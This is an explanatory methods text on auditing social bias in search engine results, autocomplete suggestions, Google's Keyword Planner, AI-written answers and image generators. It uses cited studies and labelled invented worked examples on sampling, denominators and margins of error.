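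Safiya Noble, the professor who criticised Google over the mugshots, told her students for years to search Google for "black girls". The top results were pornographic, while those for "white girls" were tamer. She described this in a 2012 magazine article. According to The Markup, Google soon fixed the results without any official statement, and by 2020 the query led to groups such as Black Girls Code.

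The Markup's account gives no counts, so it is evidence about one famous query rather than about text search in general. To turn such a demonstration into an audit, coders would open each linked page and use a written rule to mark it as pornographic or not. Kappa can measure their agreement, as it does for pictures. In *"Foreign beauties want to meet you"*, Urman and Makhortykh audited Google's text results about many national and gender groups. They found that both the unpaid results and the ads sexualised women, particularly women from the Global South and East. Reporting the two separately helps because advertisers pay for the ads, while the engine's ranking selects the unpaid results.

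"White girls" is also a doubtful comparison, for the same reason as "white couple" in image search. An auditor could add the plain query "girls" as a second reference point.

People also disagreed about whether the pool or the ranking was at fault. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that pornography companies had probably produced more material for Google to associate with "black girls" than publishers who write for young Black women. Noble said search engines didn't seem to pick up the many Black communities online. An auditor could test Noble's view by collecting those communities' sites and checking whether they matched the query but ranked low.

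### Suggested searches

As a user types, a search engine suggests ways to finish the query. Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*, explain that the suggestions typically come from machine-learning systems trained on records of past searches. A prejudiced suggestion may therefore come from other users' searches.

For their 2013 paper *Why do white people have thin lips?*, the linguists Paul Baker and Amanda Potts typed the beginnings of questions, such as "why do black" and "should jews", into Google. They collected 2,690 suggested questions about 12 social groups and sorted them by the quality each question mentioned. Questions about Muslims and Jewish people often concerned appearance or behaviour, and those about white people concerned sexual attitudes. Baker's *In the press* (2013) names male, Black and gay people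 as the groups with the most negative stereotypes.

Potts rejected newspaper reports that the study had shown Google making people prejudiced. In CASS's *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’* (2013), published by the research centre where the two worked, she argued that users may have made Google racist, and pointed out that the study had not tested how readers react. She also described a blogger who looked at the pages that one offensive suggestion led to. Several of the pages tried to answer the question with evolutionary biology and criticised its premise, though he also found traces of white supremacist writing. Auditors therefore need to code a suggestion separately from the results it leads to.

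### When there is nothing to code

Search companies now block many suggestions, which complicates the comparison between groups. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) reports that Google had disabled suggestions for frequently targeted groups. None of the three engines in that study gave stereotypical suggestions about LGBTQ+ people, and Yahoo gave the most offensive ones about other groups. *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (2023), by Alina Leidinger and Richard Rogers, found that Google and DuckDuckGo moderated heavily and Yahoo much less. Suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples were the most moderated. Suggestions about age and gender were moderated less and still included derogatory stereotypes.

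If an engine blocks most suggestions about a group, the audit's result depends on the denominator. In an invented example, an auditor types 20 openings about one group into two engines.

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Openings that bring up suggestions | 20 | 4 |
| Suggestions | 100 | 20 |
| Negative suggestions | 20 | 6 |
| Negative share of suggestions | 20% | 30% |
| Negative suggestions per opening typed | 1.0 | 0.3 |

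Engine B looks worse when measured by the share of its suggestions that are harmful, but better when measured by how often a user sees a harmful suggestion. It also offers no suggestions for 16 of the 20 openings, including any harmless ones. An audit should report both measures and the number of openings that get no suggestions.

An empty list of suggestions is also ambiguous, because the engine may have blocked them or may have had too few past searches to draw on. Adding harmless openings, such as "where do most … live", would help to tell these apart. If an engine completes that phrase for Canadians and nurses but not for Muslims, it is probably filtering by the group's name. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (2024) cautiously calls suppressed and inconsistent suggestions only potential moderation.

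Users seem to want some filtering of autocomplete suggestions. *Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (Information Matters, 2026) describes interviews in which people held search companies responsible for inappropriate suggestions and expected more moderation from search than from social media. They found it hard to say how a company should balance information quality against diversity of viewpoints.

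In July 2020, The Markup found the same problem in Google's Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms that advertisers can buy. It entered "Black girls" and received 435 terms. Google's own filter had marked 203 of them (47%) as "adult ideas", and many of the other 232 were also pornographic. Most terms for Latina and Asian girls, and for Black, Latino and Asian boys, were pornographic too. "White girls" and "White boys" returned no terms, and Google didn't explain why.

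After The Markup asked about this, Google apparently blocked all terms combining a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys". A repeat of the test would find no difference between the groups, so the problem could appear fixed. But The Markup had also complained that the tool offered little to businesses trying to reach young Black, Latino and Asian people with ordinary products, and those businesses now get an empty list for these terms.

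### Answers that change from run to run

AI-written answers, such as Google's AI Overviews or the replies of chatbots that search the web, name a few people in a paragraph and link to sources. An auditor should count the people named and the authors cited separately. For example, an answer about leading architects might name four men and one woman but link to six articles, three of them by women. Women would then be 20% of the people named and 50% of the authors cited.

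The ordinary search results for the same question can serve as a rough pool of the people an AI answer could have named. If women are 30% of the people named on the top ten pages and 20% of those named in the answer, the step that writes the answer may have lowered their share by 10 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the model can also use pages further down the list or what it learned in training.

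Control pairs are enough to estimate noise in ordinary search, but an AI answer can change its wording, and the people it names, every time. An auditor therefore has to repeat questions, but may need only a few runs of each if the aim is an average over many questions. As an invented example, suppose women's share of the people named has a standard deviation of 20 points between questions and 30 points between runs of the same question. The variance of an average over *n* questions with *m* runs each is then (20² + 30² ÷ m) ÷ n.

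| 500 answers, divided as | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 500 questions, once each | 3.2 points |
| 100 questions, 5 times each | 4.7 points |
| 25 questions, 20 times each | 8.3 points |

As with labelling images, adding questions helps more than repeating them, though the auditor needs a few repeats to measure the noise. A claim about one question needs far more runs. Twenty runs would leave a margin of error of 13 points, and a hundred would leave about 6.

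Chatbots without search can give very different answers to the same question. Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*, asked three language models questions of the form "Why are old women so…" about roughly 150 groups. When they asked why Black children were so angry, one answer told the children to stop making excuses and another called the idea a harmful stereotype. If they had asked only once, their conclusion would have depended on which answer came up.

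They also sorted replies into full refusals, partial refusals and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo had few gaps in its moderation, Llama 2 showed none, and Falcon often produced a stereotype and then criticised it. The models are now old and the figures were preliminary, but the categories are still useful because a refusal, like an empty list of suggestions, contains no content to code. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, a 2024 study that builds on this work, measured refusals alongside toxicity, sentiment and regard (how favourably a text portrays a group). Adding safety instructions improved the models' answers, but prompts about ethnic groups and sexual orientation still produced many toxic ones.

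### Pictures made on request

An image generator has no index or ranking, so there is no pool to compare its output with. For the February 2026 audit *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a human being", "an individual", "a person" and "someone". He ran each prompt 400 times on each model, for 3,200 pictures in total, and classified the faces with the open-source program DeepFace.

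| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| Women, "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| Women, "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| Women, "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| Women, all four prompts | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| People classified as white | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

Pooling the models would give 61.5% women, a mild skew that matches neither model. With 400 runs, the margin of error for any one prompt is at most 5 points. But the 1,600 pictures come from only four wordings, so the margin is wider for a claim about neutral prompts in general. If the wording is the sampling unit, the margin for Gemini's average is about 10 points, and its skew toward women appears to be general. The margin for GPT Image's average is about 50 points, so its skew toward men may not extend to other wordings.

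DeepFace's errors can't explain the gender figures, although Feng and Shah had found it unreliable on search results. Where it classified 99.2% of the faces as men, it can't have mistaken many men for women. For Gemini, it classified 99.5% as women, so it can't have mistaken many women for men.

The race figures have no such check, because a program that wrongly labelled darker-skinned people as white would also report about 96%. Gemini's pictures for "a person" averaged 5.14 on the ten-step Monk scale, near the middle, which is odd if nearly everyone pictured is white. Balestri suggests that make-up and warm lighting darkened the measured skin tones. A few hundred labels from human coders would help settle whether the program's race labels are right.

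### The prompt behind the prompt

Many image generators use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied this hidden step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and combined them with 31 pairs of a place and a language, such as Italy and Italian. Including the plain English versions, there were 8,960 prompts.

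They measured how much each rewritten prompt differed in meaning from the rewritten plain version, with 0 meaning no difference. Prompts for the United States differed least (0.21 to 0.31), while Finnish prompts for Finland differed by up to 0.47. The rewriting also added stock details regardless of subject. For Swiss and Nordic settings, 77 to 96% of the prompts contained at least one of ten typical words, such as "snow" or "chalet".

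To test whether the rewriting changes the pictures, the researchers gave the original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten ones to two other models that do no rewriting. The test covered only the United States, Britain, Australia and India. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotypes, such as kangaroos for Australia and pubs for Britain. Each model drew from both versions, so the models' own tendencies can't explain the difference. For India, though, even the original prompts produced some stereotypes.

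The study measured cultural stereotypes, but the same design would also work for measuring the share of women or of any race. An auditor could save the rewritten text and count how often "someone" becomes "a young woman". The auditor could then separate the part of the gap that the original words produce from the part that the rewriting adds. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* doesn't discuss rewriting, so its figures describe the two systems as a whole. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected an older male bias, and hidden rewriting is one way a company could do that.

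### Generated pictures in image search

Websites publish AI-made pictures, and an image engine can index them like any others. This matters for anyone repeating an older audit. If *w* is the proportion of people on a results page who come from AI-made pictures,

women's share of the page = (1 − w) × share among photographed people + w × share among generated people

Suppose, using invented figures, that women are 42% of the photographed people on a results page and that a fifth of all the people on the page are AI-generated. Women would be 52% of the people on the page if the generated people had the gender mix of Balestri's Gemini pictures, and 39% if they had that of his GPT Image pictures. In the Gemini case, an auditor who compared the page with one from 2013 might credit the search company with closing the gap, although neither the photographs nor the ranking had changed.

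Coders should therefore mark pictures that the page credits to an AI tool, or that look generated, and report the group share with and without them, as they would for drawings. They will miss some generated pictures, so the second share is only an estimate. Results pages that auditors saved before such pictures became common are useful because they show the mix of photographs before generated pictures changed it.
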